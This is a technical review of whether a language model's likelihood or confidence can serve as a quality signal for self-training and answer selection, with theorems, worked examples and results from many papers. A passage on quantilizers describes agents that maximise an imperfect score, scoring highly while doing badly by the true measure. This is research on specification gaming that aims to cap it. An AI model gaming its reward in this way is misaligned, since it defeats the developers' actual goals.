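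This method has difficulty with near-ties. If the two likeliest outputs have probabilities 0.30 and 0.29, the power must reach about 65 to make the first nine times as likely as the second, whereas for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a power of 4.3 is enough. The guarantee therefore requires a *margin condition*, that on every prompt y\* is at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other output, and the number of samples grows like 1/γ². Best-of-N fine-tuning needs no margin, because once both outputs are in the batch it selects the likelier one, however small the difference. A near-tie is harmless if the two outputs are wordings of the same answer, though the theorem would still count the second as a failure.

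The basic reinforcement-learning method uses only two outputs per prompt but requires good coverage for every model in the class. A version that deliberately explores unusual outputs can work without coverage. For a simple class of models with d parameters, this version needs a number of samples polynomial in d, while best-of-N fine-tuning can need exponentially many. Huang and colleagues call this example stylised, since anyone who knew the model's parameters could sharpen the model by rescaling them.

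### Likelihood as a score in practice

The main experiments covered seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The tasks were GSM8K, the harder MATH dataset, ProntoQA's true/false logic puzzles, and college biology, physics and chemistry questions. For each question, the researchers sampled up to 50 outputs and kept the one with the highest sequence probability.

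Selecting the most likely of several samples always beat drawing a single ordinary sample. It beat greedy decoding, a harder baseline, on at least one task for every model and with at least one model for every task, but not in every combination. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases more samples lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be very informative or because selection favoured short answers with little reasoning. Length-normalised likelihood and majority voting generally gave larger gains than the raw sequence probability on which the theorems are based.

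Huang and colleagues also compared the likelihoods of correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers had higher log probabilities in all four combinations of model and dataset that they plotted. The difference was noticeable for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH but small on ProntoQA. Easy questions could account for part of the difference, as with a pooled AUROC, so the best-of-N results are better evidence for training.

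For the training experiments, the researchers kept the most likely of 50 outputs for each prompt and fine-tuned small adapters on the outputs they kept. The gains below are for single samples from the trained model, relative to greedy decoding from the original.

| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy | Rise in average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.2% ± 2.4 | 48.3 |
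| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% ± 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 | 1.5 |

Training gave the models some of the benefit of search, though Phi-3.5-Mini didn't fully match the results of selection at inference time. The figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose combinations that had already done well with selection and reported the best checkpoint from each run. On GSM8K, accuracy was noisy during training, and likelihood tracked it less well than on the other tasks. All four runs sampled from the original model only once. Longer self-training on majority votes can end in a sudden collapse, according to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026).

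### What separates the likeliest output from a correct one

The theorems guarantee that training reaches y\*, whether or not y\* is correct. In the earlier example, the three outputs have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the first is right, squaring the probabilities raises accuracy from 50% to 66%, and taking fifth powers raises it to 92%. If the first is wrong and the other two are right, the same steps lower accuracy from 50% to 34% and 8%, respectively.

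Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, supply the missing condition. Let π_α be the original distribution raised to the power α and rescaled, which is also what the reinforcement-learning method aims for when α = 1 + 1/β. As α increases, the average quality R of the outputs changes at the rate

dR/dα = Cov(quality, log π(y | x))

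where the covariance is over outputs drawn from π_α for the same prompt. A little more sharpening helps exactly when the likelier of those outputs tend to be better.

The sign can change as α increases, because π_α changes. Suppose a wrong output has probability 0.30, two correct ones have 0.25 each, and twenty other wrong ones have 0.01 each. Accuracy starts at 50% and rises to 58% at α = 2, as the unlikely wrong outputs lose weight. By α = 5 it has fallen to 45%, because the most likely output, which is wrong, has gained weight. A positive correlation in ordinary samples therefore doesn't guarantee that strong sharpening is safe.

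Tomihari and Sato tested sharpening with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They sampled approximately from π₄, and trained a copy of the model on such samples for 500 other problems. They also tried a simpler method, *low-temperature sampling*, which raises the probability of each next token to the power 4 and rescales. For the last column, they chose the sample with the highest likelihood out of four, where likelihood is averaged per token, as it is throughout these experiments.

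| Model and sampling method | Accuracy of a single sample | Accuracy of the likeliest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary | 50.8% | 68.0% |
| Original, low temperature | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Original, approximate π₄ | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Trained copy, ordinary | 64.3% | 76.4% |
| Trained copy, low temperature | 72.2% | 76.8% |

Approximate sampling from π₄ added 20.6 points, of which low temperature alone accounts for 17.5. The trained copy kept much of the benefit without the compute-heavy search. In a control model with random weights, sharpening raised likelihoods but left accuracy at zero. The researchers couldn't fully rule out that the test problems were in the models' pretraining data. If Qwen had trained on them, its likelihoods might predict correctness better on these problems than on new ones.

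### Sharpening at the time of use

Low temperature and π_α can favour different outputs. In the example with "Let" and "Since", applying a power of 2 to the first token raises the probability of "Let" from 60% to 69%. Applying the same power to whole outputs instead gives "Since" a probability of 65%, because its probability is concentrated in one continuation. Tomihari and Sato prove the general result that sharpening whole outputs favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated. A token-by-token method can't reproduce this effect without looking ahead.

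*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) approximated π_α by repeatedly resampling part of an output and accepting or rejecting the change according to the model's probabilities. Without further training, a base model sampled this way gave single answers that were about as accurate as those from a model trained with a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes more accurate. The procedure was slow, but *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting the delay more than tenfold, and *Power-SMC* (2026), which extends many partial outputs in parallel, reports a speed-up of up to 17.6 times.

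Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question why these methods work. They found that the samplers don't come close to π_α with realistic amounts of computation. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 partial outputs, a few soon carried nearly all the weight, and the final outputs shared only six distinct beginnings. A cruder method, which periodically keeps the most likely partial outputs and copies them, recovered most of the gains.

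Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini models to match π₄ much more closely. This beat low-temperature sampling only when the original model was already fairly well suited to the task. The result fits the covariance condition, since approximating π_α more accurately helps only if likelihood and quality agree. It also suggests that the practical benefit comes from selecting likely outputs and depends little on the exact shape of the target distribution.

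Sharpening may also reduce the variety among samples that later selection depends on. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that when a model's samples are too alike, best-of-N has less to choose from and a vote can settle on a stable wrong answer. But in Talwar and colleagues' tests, modest fine-tuning towards π₄ raised the chance that at least one of several samples was correct.

### Coverage of good answers and errors in the score

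The coverage coefficient C concerns the model's most likely output, but a developer wants the model to cover good outputs. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure how often a response drawn from a reference distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. If the reference responses are good and the score recognises correct answers, best-of-N succeeds if and only if this frequency is low.

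Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token training can improve this kind of coverage faster than it reduces log loss. A model may give zero probability to a rare response that never appears in the training data. Its expected log loss is then infinite, but coverage falls only by the small share of cases in which that response comes up. In their graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's fit to the data, measured by KL divergence, kept improving.

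Good coverage leaves the problem of choosing. In the 2024 experiments, 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, so likelihood often failed to pick out a correct answer that was already there. (On the true/false and multiple-choice tasks, guessing alone would make a correct answer nearly certain to appear.)

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse selection with an imperfect score, which may come from a separate reward model or from the language model itself. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall of best-of-N relative to a chosen source of good outputs is at most, up to constants,

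C′ log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between score and quality over the model's own samples, and C′ is the coverage of the good outputs. If the comparison is with one particular output of probability 0.02, C′ is 50. The first term falls as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain something good. The second term grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output that the score badly overrates. Suppose a score is accurate except on 1% of outputs, which are wrong but get the highest score. A single sample has a 1% chance of being one of these outputs, but a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, in which case selection will pick it.

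The 2025 paper gives a more cautious algorithm. It chooses outputs at random, with weights proportional to how far the score exceeds a threshold, so that a very high score can't dominate as it does in best-of-N. With a suitable setting, the shortfall is at most about ε√C′, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can in general improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a fixed setting, the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. In tests on GSM8K with a separate reward model as the score, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the cautious algorithm avoided the decline.

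## The view that likelihood measures something other than quality

The probability of a string is the chance that the model produces that exact wording, which is different from the chance that the statement is true. Suppose a model can word the correct answer to a question in five ways, each with probability 12%, and a wrong answer in only one way, with probability 40%. The correct answer has a total probability of 60%, but the most likely string is the wrong answer.

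Training that favours likely strings would make this model worse. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them lowers the share of correct answers from 60% to 31%, and raising them to the fourth power instead lowers it to 4%. Keeping the most likely of ten samples selects the wrong answer unless all ten are correct, which happens 0.6% of the time.

### Competition between wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests. In a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list, leaving less for the listed answer. Similarly, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

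Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:", so that a rare wording is no longer at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another science test, so the correction can also remove useful information.

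Competition between wordings can't change the chosen answer if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). If a test listed only one of the five correct wordings above, the unlisted strings would have 48% of the probability and the gap would be 28 points, so competition could change the answer. It couldn't if the unlisted strings had only 5% and the gap stayed the same.

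### Empty translations and repeated phrases

Machine translation provided an early and extreme example. Translation systems usually relied on beam search, which extends several likely partial translations in parallel and can miss the most likely complete one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) translated 2,169 English sentences into German with an exact search that always finds the most likely translation. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search scored 30.3. Beam search did better because it missed the most likely output for more than half of the sentences.

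A model's most likely output can be one that it hardly ever produces. An empty translation needs only one unlikely token, the marker that ends the text, whereas the probability of a full translation is the product of many token probabilities. If a translation has 30 tokens with probability 0.75 each, its probability is about 0.00018. An empty output with probability 0.001 is more than five times as likely, even though it would turn up only once in a thousand samples.

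With length normalisation, the highest-scoring translations were roughly the right length but still not the best. Stahlberg and Byrne found these translations for about half of the test sentences, and they scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 for beam search without normalisation.

These failures came partly from how developers trained the systems. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) points to label smoothing, a technique meant to keep a model from becoming too confident in the reference translation. It lowers the probability of each reference token by about five percentage points, and these reductions compound over a long sentence. A model trained this way isn't minimising plain log loss, so its failures are weaker evidence about models that do.

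In open-ended writing, the most likely text tends to repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, to generate 5,000 passages with each of several methods, and compared them with human text. The table shows perplexity, which is lower for more probable text, and the share of passages that ended in a repeating phrase.

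| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

These perplexities correspond to a typical token probability of 0.67 for greedy decoding and 0.08 for human text. Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Ordinary sampling, by contrast, draws too many unlikely tokens and often becomes incoherent. Nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, came closest to human text in perplexity. For this kind of writing, good text has a middling likelihood, and both higher and lower values suggest lower quality. The 2019 paper suggests that human text isn't the most probable because people avoid stating the obvious.

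### Retraining likelihood to follow quality

If likelihood doesn't follow quality, further training might make it do so. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues tried this with a method called SLiC in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2023, first released in 2022). They argue that the problem comes from training data with only one reference text for each input. Such data teaches a model to give plausible texts a high probability, but doesn't directly teach it which of two plausible texts is better.

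SLiC samples several candidates from the model and measures how similar each one is to the reference text, using the model's own internal representations. It then takes pairs of candidates and trains the model to make the more similar one likelier. For a better candidate y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

max(0, β − log p(y⁺ | x) + log p(y⁻ | x))

The loss is zero once the better candidate's log probability is higher by at least β. A second term keeps the model close to its starting point.

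Before this training, considering more candidates and choosing the most likely one eventually made the output worse. Afterwards, quality kept rising with the number of candidates in beam search tests of up to 20. Length normalisation had raised average scores by about 5% on four summarisation datasets, but now made almost no difference. The benefits persisted in models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters.

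These results show that developers can make likelihood a better guide to quality, but SLiC needs reference texts to do this. It also calibrates only the ranking of candidates, and similarity to a reference summary doesn't guarantee that a candidate is true.

### Confidence on tasks with checkable answers

The early failures involved weak models and tasks with many acceptable outputs. Confidence has since proved more useful on mathematics and other tasks with a checkable answer, as the gains from choosing the likeliest of 50 outputs showed. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to improve voting among long chains of reasoning. The paper measures confidence as the average negative log probability of the most likely candidates for each token. This average is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low probabilities.

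On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 91.8% of the time with a single attempt and 97.0% with a majority vote over 512 attempts. Keeping only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings, and weighting their votes by confidence, raised accuracy to 99.9%, a gain over the plain vote of less than one problem. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the same method raised a smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%. Keeping all the attempts and weighting their votes by average confidence made almost no difference on either test.

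Fu and colleagues also plotted the confidence of correct and incorrect attempts and found a clear separation. But the plot pools 30 problems, so some of the separation may only reflect differences in difficulty between the problems.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured the two effects separately for five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their best measure was the gap in log probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. It ranked a correct response above an incorrect one to the same question 61.5% of the time. In 74.0% of comparisons between two questions, its average was higher for the question the model answered correctly more often. For a simpler measure, the log probability of the top token, the figures were 52.8% and 65.9%.

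Pooling all the responses gives the best measure an AUROC of 0.799, because over 99% of the pairs then come from different questions. Excluding the questions that a model always or never got right reduces the advantage for comparing questions from 74.0% to 66.6%.

### What an average over a long solution hides

Most tokens in a long solution are close to certain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced on AIME problems. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. About half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had entropy above 0.672. The near-certain tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas. The uncertain ones included "however", "since" and "suppose", which appeared where the reasoning could take a new direction.

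An average over all these tokens can hide a mistake. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one wrong digit, which had a probability of 0.05, while the right digit had 0.90. If nothing else changes, the mistake lowers the average log probability by 0.003. Ten harmless wording choices with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6 lower it by 0.007. The steps after the wrong digit may also have probabilities close to 1, because they follow correctly from the wrong number.

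Low confidence isn't necessarily a fault at a point where the reasoning could go several ways. When Wang and colleagues made the model's choices less random only at the uncertain tokens, accuracy fell more than when they did so only at the other tokens. A score that rewards certainty everywhere would rise when the uncertain tokens were made less random, even though accuracy fell.

The kind of text also affects the average. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had higher certainty than ordinary words, as did later pieces of a word compared with the first. A solution with more formulas can therefore score higher without being more correct. Leaving out the later pieces of words didn't consistently improve the ranking. Scoring only the final answer helped a little, with an average AUROC of 0.633 for responses to the same question.

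Solution length also influences confidence scores. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested one of Fu and colleagues' scores, the lowest average confidence in any stretch of 2,048 tokens. A longer solution contains more such stretches, so its lowest value tends to be lower by chance. On MATH500, the score had an AUROC of 0.585 for telling right solutions from wrong ones to the same problem, while preferring shorter solutions achieved 0.715. Once corrected for length, the score was no better than chance on MATH500 or GSM8K. This small study used a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare.

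### Fluent and familiar text

A model can also be confident in a solution because each sentence reads naturally. To test this in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) chose the solution with the highest model confidence out of ten. They then repeated the choice after breaking the links between steps, either by hiding the earlier steps when the model scored each one or by shuffling the steps. They report that accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, and conclude that confidence mostly reflects fluency and familiarity.

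The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. The paper's text and its main table give different figures for the same comparison. In the table, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 46.2% to 39.4% when it couldn't use earlier steps. Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed on that test, but it was about 95%, which suggests that most of its candidates were right and the choice between them mattered little. The experiment shows that confidence can remain useful when it is computed without the whole argument, but not that confidence is independent of the argument.

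The view that likelihood measures familiarity has a firmer basis in how models learn. Holtzman, West and colleagues note that a language model learns what people are likely to write, and log loss rewards it for predicting their misconceptions too. A model that predicted the same texts more accurately wouldn't assign a widespread myth a lower probability.

### The same answer from the model and from a user

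A model's confidence in an answer can change even when the answer stays the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six instruction-tuned models a question and a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version of the prompt and in the user's message in the other.

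The main test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The researchers presented all four options in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so an answer was the model's "own" only in the sense that the prompt attributed it to the model. They measured confidence by P(True), by a stated percentage, and by a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own.

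| Models and test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The extra confidence made calibration worse. On MMLU, ECE for the six open models was higher by 0.098 with P(True), 0.179 with percentages and 0.261 with words. The effect varied widely between models. With stated percentages, the difference in confidence was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35.4 for the larger Qwen model.

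Only one of the four MMLU options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared to come from a user. Moving an answer to the user's message therefore reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

In training, the harm depends on which outputs are compared. If every proposal appears as the model's own and gets the same boost, their ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change if the boost differs between proposals, or if the model's own answers are compared with answers attributed to someone else. The experiment concerns the confidence a model reports about a finished answer, so it doesn't show that sequence probability has the same bias.

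### What remains after grouping by meaning

Supporters of confidence can reply that answer-level confidence avoids the wording problem. In the opening example, it gives the right answer its full 60%. It would also give the empty translation only about one vote in a thousand. Counting samples avoids the own-answer effect too, because it doesn't ask the model to judge its own answer. Base models are well calibrated on their most common answers, which supports this reply.

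Grouping doesn't help when the most common meaning is wrong. Suppose 60% of a model's samples repeat a misconception and the other 40% give the correct answer. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of five 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time. The model could still be calibrated on average, but training on its majority answers would reinforce errors like this one.

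Mallappa's results give an idea of how often this can happen. With 16 solutions to each of 300 GSM8K problems, at least one solution was correct for 98.0% of the problems, but the majority answer was correct for only 91.0%. On the other 7%, the model found the right answer but it lost the vote. On MATH500 the difference was only half a point. We can't tell from these figures why the wrong answers won, since a shared misreading of the question would have the same effect as a misconception.

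Weighting responses by confidence can correct some of these votes, but a large majority is hard to overturn. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four responses give the same wrong answer and one is correct. Even if the correct response scores 2 and the others score 1 each, the wrong answer wins 4 to 2. In their experiments with 256 responses per question, giving more weight to responses with confident endings raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 79.7%, with gains in four of the five models.

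Grouping by final answer also treats a sound derivation and a lucky guess as equally good, and training on both would reinforce the faulty reasoning too. An essay or a story may have no final answer to group by. Two good essays can make different points, and the number of samples that resemble an essay measures how typical it is of the model's writing.

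## How a bounded error factor in confidence limits the loss

Training on confidence can work even when the confidence is wrong. If a model's confidence in every answer to a prompt is 25% too high, each answer still gets the right share of the training weight, because only the proportions between the weights matter. Damage comes from errors that vary between outputs. In the mathematical view, the *calibration factor* κ measures this variation. It is the largest ratio of confidence to quality divided by the smallest. The expected loss from training on confidence is at most κ times the expected loss from training on true quality.

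This view rests on general results about distances between probability distributions, which Cohen and Fausti (2023) present in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*. The paper does not discuss language models, and the elementary derivations that apply the results to training weights do not come from it. The numerical examples are invented.

### The ideal and proxy distributions

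Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model proposes output y, q(y) the quality of that output and c(y) the model's confidence in it. The *ideal distribution* weights the proposals by quality, and the *proxy distribution* weights the same proposals by confidence:

P_q(y) = π(y) q(y) / Z_q

P_c(y) = π(y) c(y) / Z_c

Z_q is the average quality of the proposals and Z_c is their average confidence, and dividing by them makes each set of probabilities sum to one. Suppose that c(y)/q(y) lies between a and b for every output, so that κ = b/a. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

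P_c(y) / P_q(y) = (c(y) / q(y)) × (Z_q / Z_c)

The first factor is at most b. The ratio Z_c/Z_q is the average of c/q over the ideal distribution, so it is at least a, and the second factor is at most 1/a. The product is therefore at most b/a = κ. Similarly, the first factor is at least a and the second is at least 1/b, so the product is at least 1/κ, and no output is more than κ times as likely under one distribution as under the other.

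The bound on losses follows immediately. If L(y) is any cost that is never negative, multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up gives

expected L under P_c ≤ κ × expected L under P_q

The bound covers every such cost, including costs the developer never thought to measure. If the ideal distribution never produces some kind of harmful output, neither does the proxy distribution.

For the probability of an event, such as an output being wrong, there is a tighter bound. Weighting by confidence instead of quality multiplies the weight of the wrong outputs by at most b and the weight of the right ones by at least a, so the odds of an error rise by a factor of at most κ. If the error rate is s under the ideal distribution, it is at most

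κs / (1 + (κ − 1)s)

under the proxy, which is equivalent to a formula that Cohen and Fausti derive geometrically. The difference from s is greatest when s = 1/(1 + √κ), where it equals (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). That expression therefore limits the *total variation* between the distributions, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event.

| κ | Largest possible total variation | Highest possible error rate if the ideal rate is 10% |
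|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 92% |

Cohen and Fausti prove that the total-variation bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. For κ = 4, take two outputs with ideal probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. If confidence inflates the first relative to the second by a factor of 4, odds of 1 to 2 become 2 to 1, and both probabilities change by 1/3, the most the bound allows.

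Their paper uses the logarithm of κ, a distance called the Hilbert metric. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the combined κ of successive approximations is at most the product of their individual factors. If a developer trains a small network to imitate a confidence score with κ = 2, and the imitation introduces a further factor of 1.5, the combined κ is at most 3.

### A worked example

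Suppose a model proposes three programs for one task, and the quality of a program is the share of tests it passes.

| Program | Chance of being proposed | Quality | Confidence | Confidence / quality | Ideal share | Proxy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.714 | 0.616 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.214 | 0.247 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.071 | 0.137 |

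The model is overconfident about all three programs, and most of all about the worst one, so κ = 2.5/1.125 ≈ 2.22. With no weighting, the expected error (the average share of failed tests) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.440. Weighting by true quality lowers it to 0.329. Weighting by confidence lowers it to 0.381, which is about half the improvement from weighting by true quality.

The bounds allow much worse results than this. Multiplying 0.329 by κ gives a limit of 0.730, and the odds formula gives 0.521. Both exceed the 0.440 without weighting, so a developer who knew only κ and the ideal error couldn't rule out that confidence made training worse. In this example, κ would have to be below about 1.61 for the odds formula to guarantee an improvement.

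The worst-case factor κ often shrinks when only part of the output matters. If programs B and C use the same algorithm, a developer who cares only about the choice of algorithm can add their probabilities. The ratio of confidence to quality for the pair is (0.18 + 0.10)/(0.12 + 0.04) = 1.75, and κ falls to 1.75/1.125 = 1.56. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff's, which Cohen and Fausti strengthen, merging outputs in this way, such as by grouping answers by meaning, can never increase κ. It leaves κ unchanged when all the outputs in each group have the same ratio.

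The next table applies five confidence scores to the same three programs. For ECE, a passed test counts as a correct result.

| Confidence in A, B and C | ECE | κ | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 (exact) | 0 | 1 | 0.329 |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 (25% too high) | 0.14 | 1 | 0.329 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.22 | 0.381 |
| 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 (flat) | 0 | 4 | 0.440 |
| 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 (quality squared) | 0.18 | 4 | 0.264 |

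Weighting by the flat score changes nothing, as with the flat 60% earlier. The last score has the same κ as the flat one but gives a lower error than true quality does, because it underrates the bad programs by more than the good one and so pushes training further towards program A. The ideal distribution is therefore a reference point that training can improve on, and κ counts every departure from it, including the helpful ones.

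### Limiting harm without promising a benefit

AI safety researchers had already used a similar argument for agents that pursue an imperfect goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, an alternative to agents that maximise a score. A quantilizer takes the actions that a trusted source, such as human demonstrators, would produce, ranks them by the score and picks one at random from the top fraction f. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the trusted source. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this caps the damage from anything the score leaves out, provided that the omitted part can only make outcomes worse.

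The same bound applies to keeping the most confident 40% of a model's proposals. However bad the confidence score is, the average of any non-negative loss among the kept proposals is at most 2.5 times its average among all the proposals. The developer chooses this factor, so it doesn't have to be estimated. But the unweighted proposals are a less demanding baseline than the one used with κ, which compares training on confidence with training on true quality.

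Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks and compared them with two alternatives, one that maximised the imperfect score and one that simply imitated the demonstrations. The maximiser scored highly but did badly by the true measure in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it. Compared with imitation the results were mixed. In a hopping task, a quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better, while in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee limited how much harm selection could do there, but it didn't ensure that selection helped. (The trained networks also only approximated true quantilizers, and each result averaged five runs.)

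### Overconfidence across several prompts

When overconfidence is uniform within each prompt but differs between prompts, it cancels only if the weights for each prompt are rescaled separately. Suppose half the answers in a batch are to an easy question and half are to a hard one. The model's confidence is 0.8 for every answer, but the easy question's answers all have quality 0.8 and the hard question's all have quality 0.4. κ is 1 within each question but 2 over the pooled batch, because the ratio of confidence to quality is twice as high for the hard question.

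With true quality as the weight, the easy question gets two-thirds of the total weight and the expected error is 0.33. With confidence as the weight, each question gets half and the error rises to 0.40. Making the weights for each prompt sum to one removes this distortion, but it also removes the extra weight the easy question should get for having better answers.

Reinforcement learning is sensitive to a different kind of uniform error. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes how many methods subtract from each reward the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. If confidence serves as the reward and is 0.1 too high on every output, the subtraction removes the excess. If confidence is twice the quality, every difference between outputs doubles, and that prompt has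 twice as much influence on the update. When the scores serve as weights instead, doubling them all is harmless, but adding 0.1 to each raises the share of the poorer outputs.

### Worthless outputs

The bound places no limit on the loss if a worthless output gets any confidence. When q = 0 and c > 0, the ratio c/q is infinite, and so is κ. The proxy then sometimes produces an output that the ideal distribution never would.

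The actual damage may still be small. Suppose the model also proposes a fourth program that fails every test, and that this program receives 5% of the total confidence weight. The expected error under the proxy rises from 0.381 to 0.412. A more useful bound sets the worthless outputs aside and applies κ only to the rest. If the worthless outputs have a share δ of the confidence weight, and B is the error limit for the other outputs, the overall limit is

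δ + (1 − δ)B

A developer can estimate δ with spot checks. If they draw 300 outputs from the proxy distribution and none is worthless, δ is below 1% with about 95% confidence.

This repair doesn't help with questions that have a single right answer. Each answer is either right or wrong, so its quality is 1 or 0, and all the wrong answers are worthless in this sense. Their share δ is then just the error rate, which is what the bound was supposed to limit. For such tasks, an exact formula is more informative:

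odds of error after weighting = odds before × (mean confidence in wrong outputs / mean confidence in right outputs)

For the ten outputs in the earlier calibration table, the two means are 0.54 and 0.73, so weighting by confidence multiplies the odds of an error by 0.74.

Another way to keep κ finite is to define an output's quality as the success rate of all outputs with the same confidence. Perfect calibration then means κ = 1, even for the flat 60%, but the ideal distribution is a weaker target because it no longer separates right from wrong answers that share a confidence level.

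### Turning an additive error into a factor

Researchers usually report confidence errors as differences, such as "within five percentage points". A difference limits κ only when quality isn't too low. Suppose confidence is within ε of quality for every output, and no output has quality below q₀, where q₀ is larger than ε. The ratio c/q then lies between 1 − ε/q₀ and 1 + ε/q₀, so

κ ≤ (q₀ + ε) / (q₀ − ε)

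For an error of 0.05, the limit on κ is 1.22 if every output has a quality of at least 0.5. It rises to 3 if the minimum quality is 0.1, and to 11 if the minimum is 0.06. At a minimum of 0.05, κ has no finite limit, because an output of that quality could have a confidence of zero.

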